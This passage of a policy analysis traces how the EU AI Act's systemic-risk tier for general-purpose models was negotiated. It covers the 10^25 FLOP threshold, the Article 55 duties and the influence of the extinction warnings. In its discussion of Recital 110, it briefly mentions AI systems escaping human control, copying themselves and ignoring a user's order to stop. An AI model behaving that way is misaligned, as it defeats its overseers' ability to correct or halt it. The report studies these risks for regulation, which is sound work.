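| 17 October to 7 November | Spanish Presidency | "Very capable", later "high-impact", with criteria unsettled | Transparency | Additional requirements, with adversarial evaluations |
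| 18 November | France, Germany and Italy | No tier | A model card, without penalties at first | None |
| 19 November | Commission | "Systemic risks" | Text unpublished | Codes of practice |
| 28 November | Spanish Presidency | 10^26 operations, 10,000 business users, or a decision by the AI Office | Evaluate and document the model, inform firms that build on it, respect copyright, summarise training content, mark synthetic output | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model, help with codes |
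| 7 December | Spanish Presidency | 10^25 operations, benchmarks, or a decision by the AI Office | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, respect copyright, summarise training content | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model |

### What Parliament gave up and what it kept

Parliament lost most of its demands on models below the threshold. Their providers do not have to look for risks to fundamental rights, examine their data for bias, run a quality management system or register the model in a database, all of which Article 28b required. The word "corrigibility" is missing from the November draft, even for the strongest models. The duty to save energy became a duty to report energy consumption in the model's documentation. The AI Office remained, but as a department of the Commission without its own legal personality. The Presidency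 justified this as the best use of resources.

These losses were worst for the members who cared most about existing harms. A recruitment program could easily run on a mid-sized model. Parliament's text required the maker of that model to look for foreseeable discrimination before release. The deal requires it to describe the model, its training data and its limitations, and leaves the software firm to find any discrimination. Members who feared loss of control lost less, because the models most likely to cause it were above the threshold anyway.

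In return, Parliament kept binding duties in the law itself, which the three governments had refused as late as the end of November. Every maker must give documentation to firms that build on its model, as the smaller German companies had asked. The summary of training material covers all the content, whereas Article 28b had covered only copyrighted works. Parliament also prevailed on who may change the threshold later. Spain had wanted to update it through implementing acts, which national governments supervise, but the negotiators agreed on delegated acts, which Parliament can veto.

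The deal went further than Parliament had in June on two points. The makers of the strongest models must report serious incidents, a duty that Parliament's negotiators had drafted in April and then dropped. They must also reduce systemic risks, and the Commission decides whether they have done enough. Kutterer sums up the agreement as Parliament's substance in the Council's structure, with elements of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That describes the rules for the strongest models fairly well, but the rules for models below the threshold keep little of Parliament's substance.

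Article 28b never became law. When Parliament approved the deal on 13 March 2024, its new position replaced the amendments of June 2023 (European Parliament, 2024).

### Why a tier suited people who disagreed

The negotiators could agree on a threshold without agreeing about the danger. Those who feared losing control of AI expected the danger to come from the most capable models and wanted the strictest duties to apply to them. RCG, a Spanish-speaking group that studies global catastrophic risks, had recommended this to the negotiators. Its *AI Act Trilogue* proposed identifying "frontier models" by computing power and holding them to especially stringent requirements, and argued that this would ease worries about burdens on everyone else.

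Someone who thought extinction was a fantasy but worried about European start-ups could accept the same threshold, because few European companies were above it. Taylor Wessing expected the strictest duties to affect mainly non-European providers. Members who cared about existing harms got at least some documentation for every model. They also got a notion of systemic risk that, in the November draft, included harm to public health and to "the society as a whole".

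The wording of that draft also helped. Spain reasoned that the outputs of a very capable model may not be known or understood when the company releases it, and that the model may therefore raise systemic risks. It gave no estimate of how likely a disaster was. People could accept this reasoning whether they put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or at zero, so the surveys that Geese relied on in the plenary were no longer necessary to the argument.

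The EU also had a recent model for such a tier in the Digital Services Act, which sets stricter rules for platforms with more than 45 million users a month. Under a recital in Spain's draft, a model inside one of these platforms would normally count as compliant if the platform met its existing duties. Even officials who had never thought about runaway AI had already worked with a law that required the largest companies to assess "systemic risks".

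The tier was less suited to people worried about social harm. A compute threshold is a crude way to find such harm, because a model trained with little compute but used by thousands of employers may do more of it than a model trained with far more compute that few people use. When the negotiators removed the automatic effect of the number of business users, they made the tier depend more on a model's capabilities and less on how many people it affects.

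The two sides have also described the compromise very differently. In November 2023 the Presidency presented it to governments as imposing very limited obligations. Voss, Clune and Hahn argued in a March 2025 letter that the Act made model testing mandatory.

Each side was right about part of the text. The makers of the strongest models have a legal duty to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, as the members insisted. But the deal set no test that a model has to pass, and the negotiators left the list of risks and the methods for assessing them to the codes. A government that wanted light rules could hope that the drafters of the codes would write them.

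## What the adopted Act counts as a systemic risk

The December deal left the methods for finding systemic risks to the codes, but the negotiators defined the term in the Act. The definition is point 65 of *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's maker to the firms that build on the model and their customers.

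The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to impact on the market, probably because the EU passed the Act largely under its power to regulate the internal market. This part of the definition does not exclude the dangers in the warnings of 2023, since a disaster that killed large numbers of Europeans would certainly disrupt the market.

The definition's wording on capabilities excludes more. If a small, cheap model ranks women below men, the harm does not depend on capabilities that only the strongest models have. A lawyer could therefore argue that this harm is not a systemic risk, even if thousands of employers use the model and even though the definition mentions fundamental rights.

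Point 64 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Read literally, this relative test covers only the few best models at any time, and a model would drop out once its rivals had passed it, even though it had become no safer. The negotiators also set a fixed threshold for training compute, which covers more models every year.

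The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It sets no minimum probability, so a small chance of an enormous harm can count. This matters for dangers to which specialists assign a 5 or 10 per cent chance without being able to explain how they arrived at the figure.

### What "systemic risk" meant before

Financial regulators used the term "systemic risk" first, for the danger that trouble in one part of the financial system will spread and damage the whole economy. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, its creditors lost money, other banks stopped lending to each other because they did not know who was exposed, and companies that had never dealt with Lehman lost access to credit. The EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010 to watch for such dangers. Its founding regulation describes systemic risk as a risk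 of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Banking supervisors also keep a list of global systemically important banks, which must hold extra capital, however well they are managed, because their failure would cause widespread harm.

The Digital Services Act of 2022 broadened the term without defining it. Under its Article 34, very large platforms and search engines must assess four groups of systemic risks:

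- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

These risks can arise without any collapse. For example, a recommendation algorithm that shows false claims about vaccines to millions of people may be working as its designers intended, and the platform's size makes the risk systemic.

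The AI Act's definition of systemic risk draws on both financial regulation and the Digital Services Act. The phrase "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" closely follows the Digital Services Act, as does the concern for fundamental rights and public security. The condition about the value chain is closer to finance, because a fault in one model can spread to hundreds of products, much as one bank's losses spread to other banks. Supervisors treat a bank as systemic because other institutions depend on it, and the EU treats a platform as systemic because so many people use it. The AI Act instead classifies a model as posing systemic risk mainly because of what it can do, possibly before anyone outside the company has used it.

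The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is much broader than the one used in banking. It includes the risk that a model with few users helps one person make a dangerous virus, although in that case no system would have failed and nothing but the virus would have spread.

### Recital 110 beside the warnings

Weapons, attacks and loss of human control over AI appear in *Recital 110*, one of the numbered paragraphs before the Act's articles, but not in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Recitals explain what lawmakers meant and help courts interpret the articles, but they impose no duties.

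The recital first lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. A second list covers risks highlighted in "international approaches", and it contains almost everything in the recital that resembles the warnings about catastrophic risk. Several of its items repeat the G7's October 2023 code of conduct for AI developers nearly word for word. The phrase about control comes from the declaration that governments signed at the Bletchley Park summit a few days later.

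| Risk in recital 110 | Closest point in the pause letter | Closest point in the extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Systems that nobody can reliably control | Extinction, with no cause named |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | None | Pandemics and nuclear war, as comparisons |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | None | None |
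| Use of tools, control of physical systems, interference with critical infrastructure | None | None |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Nonhuman minds that might "outnumber" people | None |
| Major accidents, harm to public health and safety | None in particular | Pandemics, as a comparison |
| Disinformation and threats to democracy | Propaganda, political disruption | None |
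| Bias, discrimination and loss of privacy | None | None |
| A chain reaction that affects up to a whole city | None | None |

The phrase about control is the best match. "Alignment" is the researchers' term for getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, and the signatories of the pause letter had asked for systems that were more "aligned" as well as safer. The recital's wording is much milder, because an "issue of control" could be an AI assistant that deletes files after its user told it to stop, or a system that nobody can switch off. The signatories were thinking of the second when they asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation.

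The recital's item on weapons, which mentions nuclear danger, is about the risk that a model could lower "barriers to entry" for people who want to design, obtain or use a weapon. The extinction statement also mentions nuclear war, along with pandemics, but its signatories used both only to show how seriously the world should take AI, without claiming that AI would cause either. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety came much closer to the risk in the recital when he told reporters that people might use AI to make bioweapons.

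Neither text has a counterpart to the recital's item on cyber offence, which covers finding weaknesses in software, exploiting them, and using models in actual attacks. The next item, on tools, also matters because a model with access to other software might interfere with a power station directly, while one that only writes text needs a person to carry out its suggestions.

Of the systemic risks listed in the Act's preamble, self-replication is the closest to science fiction. If a model could copy itself to other computers, switching off one copy would leave the rest running, so a loss of control would be much harder to reverse. The pause letter hinted at this when it referred to minds that might outnumber us, but it did not mention copying. In June 2023 Brando Benifei promised an answer to existing risks, "not the futuristic ones", but the law he and his colleagues approved nine months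 later included self-replicating models in its preamble.

The other half of the recital is closer to the concerns of the members and organisations that wanted existing harms addressed first. They had complained about discrimination, privacy and the concentration of control over information, and the recital names the first two. It also lists disinformation, which overlaps with the pause letter, whose signatories had asked first about propaganda and had called for institutions to cope with disruption to democracy. The recital has almost nothing on their question about automating away all the jobs, unless "economic security" is stretched to cover it.

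The words "extinction", "humanity" and "civilisation" do not appear in recital 110, in the definitions, or in the provisions that classify models and set the duties for models with systemic risk. The largest harm whose size the recital states is a chain reaction that affects a whole city, community or field of activity. However, the recital's list is open, since systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" its examples. A company that discovered a way for its model to kill most people could hardly argue that this was outside the definition, because the effects on public health and on society as a whole would be extreme.

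The law's preamble lists loss of control and self-replication, so a company would find it difficult to claim that it could not have foreseen these possibilities, even if it could not foresee the form they would take. Without the list, the word "foreseeable" might seem to exclude the unpredictable behaviour that worried the signatories of the pause letter.

### The two routes into the tier

A listed risk creates no duties until the law classifies the model itself as one "with systemic risk". This can happen in two ways under the European Commission's *Article 51*.

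The first is for the model to have high-impact capabilities, which the provider or the Commission can establish with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. The article does not name any benchmarks, but under it a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its cumulative training compute was greater than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication.

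The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will meet it. Companies plan their computing budgets before a large training run, so they will often know they will meet it long before the model is finished. Parliament's text of June 2023 did not require providers to announce a training run. If a provider does not give notice, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk when it finds out.

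In its notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. A company that wasted much of its computing budget on a badly designed training run, and ended up with a model that performs like others trained on a fiftieth of the compute, would have a good case. A company that merely promised to be careful with a strong model would have a much weaker one, because its promise is not a characteristic of the model. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the tier.

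The second route is a decision by the Commission, on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel. This allows it to catch a model below the threshold whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model above it. The criteria are in an annex, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. In Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, there are seven:

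- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the dataset
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
- the results of benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and its access to tools
- the model's reach in the internal market
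- the number of registered end-users

The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII is a sign of the concern about weapons. A model that handles genetic code rather than English could be dangerous at a much smaller size, and the annex gives the Commission a reason to examine it. The model would still have to be general-purpose, however, and a program that only designs proteins probably isn't.

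The adopted Act keeps the criterion of reach from the Spanish draft of November 2023, but having 10,000 registered business users in the EU now only creates a presumption that a model has a high impact on the market. The Commission weighs this along with the other criteria.

It is unclear how far the Commission could rely on reach alone to designate a model, a question that matters most to people worried about hiring software. Article 51 allows it to designate a model with an "impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and the preamble mentions significant impact due to reach as an alternative to those capabilities. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. A company with a weak but very popular model could cite that definition to challenge a designation, and the Commission could cite the annex in response.

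A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designated model, but only with new reasons and at least six months after the designation. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

### The duties in Article 55

Providers of models in the systemic-risk tier have the same documentation duties as other providers of general-purpose models, plus four more. *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, includes the recitals that explain the additional duties.

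A company whose model is classified as having systemic risk must first evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, or red-teaming. According to the recital, testing should take place particularly before the model's first release, and either the company's own staff or outsiders may do it. The evaluation must aim to identify and reduce systemic risks, so testing only the model's skill at mathematics would not comply.

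Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must also assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", including those that come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The inclusion of development matters to those worried about losing control of AI, because a model could cause harm inside the laboratory that is training it. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company that never releases a model may therefore have no such duties towards it. The Act regulates training, which was the subject of the pause letter, most clearly when a release follows.

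The third duty requires providers to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death qualifies, so the duty covers harms far smaller than those the signatories of the extinction statement had in mind. But the harm must already have happened, so a model's failed attempt to copy itself to another computer would probably not meet the definition. Aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses, which are much more useful for preventing a first disaster.

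Finally, providers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The recital mentions theft, accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and attempts to get around safety measures, and suggests securing the model's weights, the learned values that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards, and the provider cannot get them back. For the weapons and cyber risks in the recital, this duty may matter as much as testing.

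As in Spain's draft, a company can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice or by other adequate means.

### How much is 10^25?

A computer that performs a billion billion operations a second would need about four months to reach the threshold. Companies rarely publish the compute they used, but an outsider can estimate it from the number of parameters and the number of tokens, the pieces of words from which a model learns:

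training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that Max Tegmark had mentioned to the committees, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 175 billion by 300 billion gives about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold and about 120 times the compute of GPT-3.

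Meta's model is only a little more than twice the size of GPT-3, but it was trained on 52 times as much text, so the number of parameters explains little of the difference in their training compute. Meta's model would have crossed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, just over a quarter of the way through its training. Under Spain's figure of 10^26, it would have stayed outside the tier unless it had qualified by another route.

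For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates only about 37 billion per token. The company reports training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. Counting all of them would wrongly give about 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

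The estimates also tend to be too low for legal purposes, because the formula covers only the main training run, while the Act counts cumulative compute. According to Recital 111, the total includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation if their purpose is to improve the model before release. This prevents a company from splitting one large run into several smaller ones to stay under the threshold.

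### Compute as a marker of danger

The recital describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" given the state of the art at the time, and says the threshold should be adjusted and benchmarks added later.

The compute threshold is practical because a company can work out the compute of a planned run in advance, and a regulator can check the figure against the hardware and the electricity bill. A threshold based on tests would have started an argument about every model, because nobody yet agreed on the tests. The compute threshold also concentrates the burden on companies that can afford it, since a firm able to pay for 10^25 operations can also pay for safety testing. More compute, used well, has generally produced more capable models, as in the step from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1.

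AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute works best as a first filter to show regulators where to look more closely, and that it should not determine on its own what safeguards a company needs. The Act is mostly consistent with this. A company whose model crosses the compute threshold must look for risks and reduce them, but the measures it must take depend on the risks it finds.

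Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, objected in the same year that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly. DeepSeek, for example, reported that its V3 model came close to the leading American models on many benchmarks, with a third of the compute that would have put it in the tier. A small model can also acquire some of a large model's abilities by learning from its answers, without the compute needed to build the large one. Newer systems also use much more compute while answering a question, but the threshold counts only the compute used to build the model.

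A model's danger also depends on more than its capability. Two companies could train equally capable models with the same compute, but the risks would differ if one company released its model's weights without any protection against misuse. Recital 110 lists release strategies, the potential to remove guardrails, and access to tools among the things that influence systemic risk, but none of these affects the presumption.

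These objections are strong against compute as a measure of danger but weaker against compute as a reason to examine a model. Providers can rebut the presumption for models that the threshold wrongly catches. The models it misses are covered only if the Commission designates them, which requires it to know about them and to have staff who can evaluate them.

### The threshold in 2025 and 2026

The Commission published guidelines for model makers on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. Their aim was "legal certainty", according to its page *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). However, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations*, a client note from the law firm Paul, Weiss, points out that the Commission gave indicative criteria for determining systemic risk but no exhaustive list or method.

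The guidelines kept the upper threshold and added a lower one. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the Commission will generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, sound, images or video. GPT-3's training took about three times that many. Between the two thresholds, which are a factor of one hundred apart, a company has to document its model but does not have to look for systemic risks.

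In December 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models that outsiders thought had passed the 10^25 threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute of AI models, had counted more than 30. Some of them are no longer near the frontier, so although they exceed the threshold, they may not match "the most advanced" models, as the definition of high-impact capabilities requires.

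The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article mentions two developments that might make a change necessary, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms let a company build an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the purpose is to catch models above a certain level of danger. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise it if the purpose is to catch only the leaders. Someone who feared biological weapons would want the threshold to track a fixed level of capability, because a model that can help a terrorist remains dangerous after a better one appears, while someone worried about the cost to European companies would want it to rise as the leading models improve.

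The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July still has the threshold of 10^25, the two-week deadline and the right to rebut. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines the other main criterion. Its publication does not commit the Commission to giving reach more weight.

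The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

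## Whether the extinction warnings shaped the law

The signatories of the pause letter feared that people would lose control of AI, and recital 110 of the adopted Act lists "unintended issues of control" among the risks of the strongest models. The similarity alone does not show that the letter influenced the Act. The negotiators may have copied the words from somewhere else, or a lobbyist may have asked for the same rule two years earlier.

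The warnings' possible influence also differs between parts of the law. Parliament voted for rules on foundation models in the spring of 2023, and the extinction statement came too late to affect the committee vote. It did come well before negotiators added the systemic-risk tier between October and December.

### The June 2023 debate, speech by speech

The word "extinction" appears once in the verbatim report of 13 June 2023, and not in a warning about AI. Philippe Olivier, a French member of Identity and Democracy, was accusing the Greens of dreaming of it. Three other members did speak of AI wiping out or threatening humanity. Benifei said "estinzione", Geese said "Aussterben", and Andrews said "an existential threat". A reliable count therefore requires reading each speech in its original language.

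The European Parliament's report lists 57 speakers apart from the chairs, of whom 55 were members and two were commissioners, Vestager and Breton. The table counts each speaker once and leaves out the ten statements that members submitted in writing.

| What the speaker mentioned | Speakers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction or an existential threat from AI | Benifei, Geese, Andrews | 3 |
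| Alarm among experts or AI companies, without extinction | Kruk, Donato, Panza, Uhrík, Tudorache | 5 |
| Only the calls for a pause, which they rejected | Breton, Zarzalejos | 2 |
| "Systemic risk" | Nobody | 0 |

One speaker in 19 raised extinction under the strictest definition, and about one in six did under the loosest, which counts any reference to the warnings.

Only one of the 55 members, Geese, gave extinction as a reason to support the law. Benifei mentioned the danger in order to set it aside, and Andrews cited Geoffrey Hinton's view without adopting it. Of the eleven speakers who mentioned ChatGPT, generative AI or general-purpose models, only Geese defended rules for such models by pointing to extinction.

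Olivier held stronger beliefs about future AI than anyone else in the chamber. He said that specialists expected machines to overtake human intelligence in 2029 and to be a billion times more intelligent than all human brains together by 2045. These are the forecasts of the American futurist Ray Kurzweil. Olivier complained that Europe had missed every technological turning point for thirty years and was becoming part of a digital third world, though such forecasts could have been a reason to demand the strictest safety rules in the world.

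Near the end of the debate, the Austrian EPP member Barbara Thaler said she had spent an hour and a half listening to arguments, mostly from the left, that served to frighten people. She described the mood fairly, but the fear was mostly of surveillance. Patrick Breyer, for instance, warned of a "dystopian future", by which he meant a state that watches everyone's movements.

It is less surprising that nobody said "systemic risk", because the text members were debating had no systemic-risk tier. The phrase's absence does show, however, that the idea of a tier did not come out of this debate.

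The count is limited as evidence of influence. Members had a minute or two each to defend or attack a text that their negotiators had finished weeks before. A shadow rapporteur alarmed by the pause letter in April might still have talked about innovation in June because his group wanted to hear about it. The speeches are good evidence of the reasons members thought worth giving in public, but they reveal little about what influenced the few people who wrote the articles.

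### Forty replies to von der Leyen

On 13 September 2023 von der Leyen read the extinction statement aloud in Parliament's largest set-piece debate of the year. The verbatim report of the sitting (European Parliament, *Tuarascáil focal ar fhocal na n-imeachtaí*, Irish edition, 2023) shows that none of the first 40 members to speak after her, including the speakers for all seven political groups, took up the statement.

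Only three of the 40 mentioned AI. Manfred Weber, the EPP leader, wanted Europe's best minds to work together on "artificial intelligence and cancer research". Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, asked the institutions to finish the AI Act as soon as possible, along with laws on data and platform workers. Jordan Bardella of Identity and Democracy came closest to von der Leyen's theme. He listed AI with Covid, war, demography and climate as challenges that required a fresh effort "au risque de disparaître" (or risk disappearing), but he was speaking of Europe and its power compared with the United States and China.

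Several speakers used the language of survival about subjects other than AI. Philippe Lamberts, co-leader of the Greens, told the chamber that respecting the planet's limits was "a question of survival". Von der Leyen's reply to the group leaders covered the rule of law, defence and the European Green Deal, which she called "paramount for our survival", but did not return to AI. Tatjana Ždanoka, a Latvian member, described Europe's place among the world's currency zones as an "existential question".

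The Spanish foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, answered for the Council, as Spain held the Presidency. He set out four priorities and a long list of laws that Spain wanted to finish, which covered electricity, gas, restoring nature, disability cards and the EU budget but not the AI Act. Spain circulated its proposal for tiers five weeks later.

These silences are only weak evidence of what members thought about AI. Von der Leyen had spoken for an hour about Ukraine, farming, migration, inflation and Chinese electric cars, and a member with one minute to reply had to choose. Members who agreed with her about AI had little reason to use that minute on it. Still, the replies make it hard to argue that Parliament as a whole was preoccupied with extinction in the weeks before the tier appeared. If the statement had an effect, it was on a small number of people.

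### The votes of February and March 2024

By 2024 members could in practice only accept or reject the whole deal. The IMCO and LIBE committees accepted it on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, and the plenary did so a month later by 523 to 46.

These totals are almost no guide to what members thought of the tier. In the committees, 82 per cent of those taking part had supported the text of May 2023, which had no tier, and 83 per cent supported the later text, which had one. In plenary the share rose from 80 to 85 per cent. Parliament had given up most of its demands on smaller models and gained a new category for the strongest, yet the majority barely changed. Most members were evidently voting on the AI Act as a whole.

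Agence Europe (2024) reported that members would vote on a provisional version of the AI Act, because the EU's legal linguists had not yet translated and corrected the text.

The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024) lists the last debate on the Act as the twelfth agenda item on 12 March. In his speech that morning on "security in a broader sense", Weber gave production, food, energy and raw materials as examples. He did not include AI, although von der Leyen had told him six months earlier that experts ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war.

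According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024), many speakers in the debate on the Act praised the text's quality and the victories Parliament's negotiators had won in the last, 37-hour trilogue. The South African site IT-Online quotes Benifei, who celebrated "the world's first binding law on artificial intelligence" and said one of its purposes was to reduce risks. Parliament's press release on the vote has one sentence on the additional requirements for the more powerful models that could pose systemic risks. In the same release, Tudorache looked ahead to changes in education, work and warfare.

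These remarks express pride in the negotiation and do not refer to the extinction statement. But press accounts are a worse source than a full count, because news agencies leave out most of what members say and could easily have left out a speech about losing control of AI.

### What the dates rule out

The order of events is stronger evidence than the speeches. The French Presidency of the Council drafted rules for general-purpose AI in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT and ten months before the pause letter, so the warnings cannot explain why general-purpose AI entered the negotiations. It entered because several governments, companies and campaigners had noticed a gap in the Commission's proposal.

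The extinction statement cannot have prompted Parliament's foundation-model articles. The committees voted for them on 11 May 2023, 19 days before the Center for AI Safety published the statement.

The pause letter's influence is harder to judge. Newspapers reported the letter on 29 March, and Parliament's negotiators had a detailed draft on foundation models by 14 April. A few officials could write an article of law in those sixteen days, and on 17 April twelve members explicitly said they shared some of the letter's concerns. However, Euractiv had reported on 14 March, eight days before the date on the letter, that the two rapporteurs were circulating obligations for general-purpose AI, including outside audits. The letter may have made the negotiators bolder or helped them persuade hesitant colleagues, but they had already started work on the rules.

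One clause in Parliament's April draft does look like a response to the letter. The signatories had asked for regulators who would track "large pools of computational capability", and the draft, which appeared soon afterwards, gave the AI Office the job of monitoring large training runs. That was unusual in a law about products and their uses. But the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, had been lobbying on the Act since 2021, so the negotiators could also have heard the idea from its staff.

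Spain put its version of the tier in writing on 17 October 2023, months after both warnings were published. The warnings could therefore have contributed to it, but so could every other event of that summer.

### Which explanation fits which part

It helps to find the earliest draft or text in which each part of the law appeared. The last column gives the best-supported source for each part, though the evidence is not conclusive for any of them.

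| Part of the law or its drafts | Earliest text | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose AI | French Presidency's draft, May 2022 | The gap in the Commission's proposal |
| Duties specific to generative AI, such as copyright summaries | Parliament's committee text, May 2023 | ChatGPT and similar products |
| Official monitoring of large training runs | Parliament's internal draft, April 2023 | The pause letter, or lobbying by the institute behind it |
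| Stricter rules for the strongest models | Spanish paper, October 2023 | A compromise between Parliament and the Council |
| A threshold of training compute | Spanish text, 28 November 2023 | The US executive order of October 2023 |
| "Issues of control" in the preamble | Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | The extinction statement, by way of the British government |

### ChatGPT

Members who explained why Parliament had added rules for models usually cited ChatGPT. Laurence Farreng, a French liberal, said in the June debate that the text had been reworked to deal with the upheavals of generative AI. Tudorache said that leaders around the world had needed "a small demonstration provided by a powerful chatbot" before they woke up. Edina Tóth, a Hungarian member, read out a rhyming speech that she had asked an AI system to write.

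Breton made a point of denying that the warnings had played a part. He told members that the EU had not waited for "ces appels" (these appeals) to act and had been working on the law since 2021. But he was defending the Commission's foresight, and in the same speech he said the EU would accept no interference from international bodies, foreign countries or private interests. He was therefore unlikely to credit an American non-profit. Farreng's remark is better evidence because she attributed a specific change to a specific cause and had nothing obvious to gain from it.

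The content of Article 28b is also consistent with alarm about a popular chatbot. Parliament wrote duties on fake images, illegal content, copyright and bias, all likely concerns about such a product.

ChatGPT does much less to explain the tier. People were struck by its popularity, and a law written in reaction to that would single out models by their number of users. The negotiators dropped Spain's automatic test based on user numbers and kept the one based on training compute, which does not depend on a model's popularity.

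The two explanations are also hard to separate. The Future of Life Institute published its letter a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, at the height of the excitement about chatbots, and called for a pause on training systems more powerful than that model. The letter would probably have attracted much less attention without ChatGPT. So even if it influenced Parliament, part of that influence was due to ChatGPT.

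### The route through Bletchley

The best evidence that the extinction statement reached the text of the law is a connection through the British government. On 26 October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement in full in a speech on AI and said that, in the most extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He was preparing the summit at Bletchley Park, where governments met on 1 and 2 November. The EU signed the summit's declaration, and recital 110 takes its phrase about control and "alignment with human intent" from that declaration.

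One link in the chain, the shared wording, is well documented, but the other is only plausible. Sunak's speech shows that he had the statement in mind as host, but officials from many countries negotiated the declaration, and some of them may have wanted the phrase for other reasons. Researchers had been writing about "alignment" for years before the statement.

If the warnings did influence the Act's wording, the effect was still modest. The wording is in a recital, which creates no duty, and Spain had already proposed stricter rules for the strongest models by the time of the summit. Politicians who took the extinction statement seriously did not always pass laws. Sunak quoted it with more conviction than any leader in Brussels, but his government passed no law on AI models. The EU was already negotiating a bill when the warnings came, and its negotiators were looking for language to describe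 what they were regulating.

### The threshold and the American order

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Four weeks later, the same number appeared in Spain's compromise text.

Spain could have arrived at 10^26 independently, since there are few round powers of ten to choose from. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, had also used 10^26 as an example of a possible threshold. But a government drafting in November would have known the American figure, and copying it made compliance easier for companies subject to both sets of rules. The American order also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for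 models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Act's annex on designating models also mentions biological sequences but gives no threshold for them.

The negotiators did not stay with the American figure, so the final threshold of 10^25 was a choice of their own.

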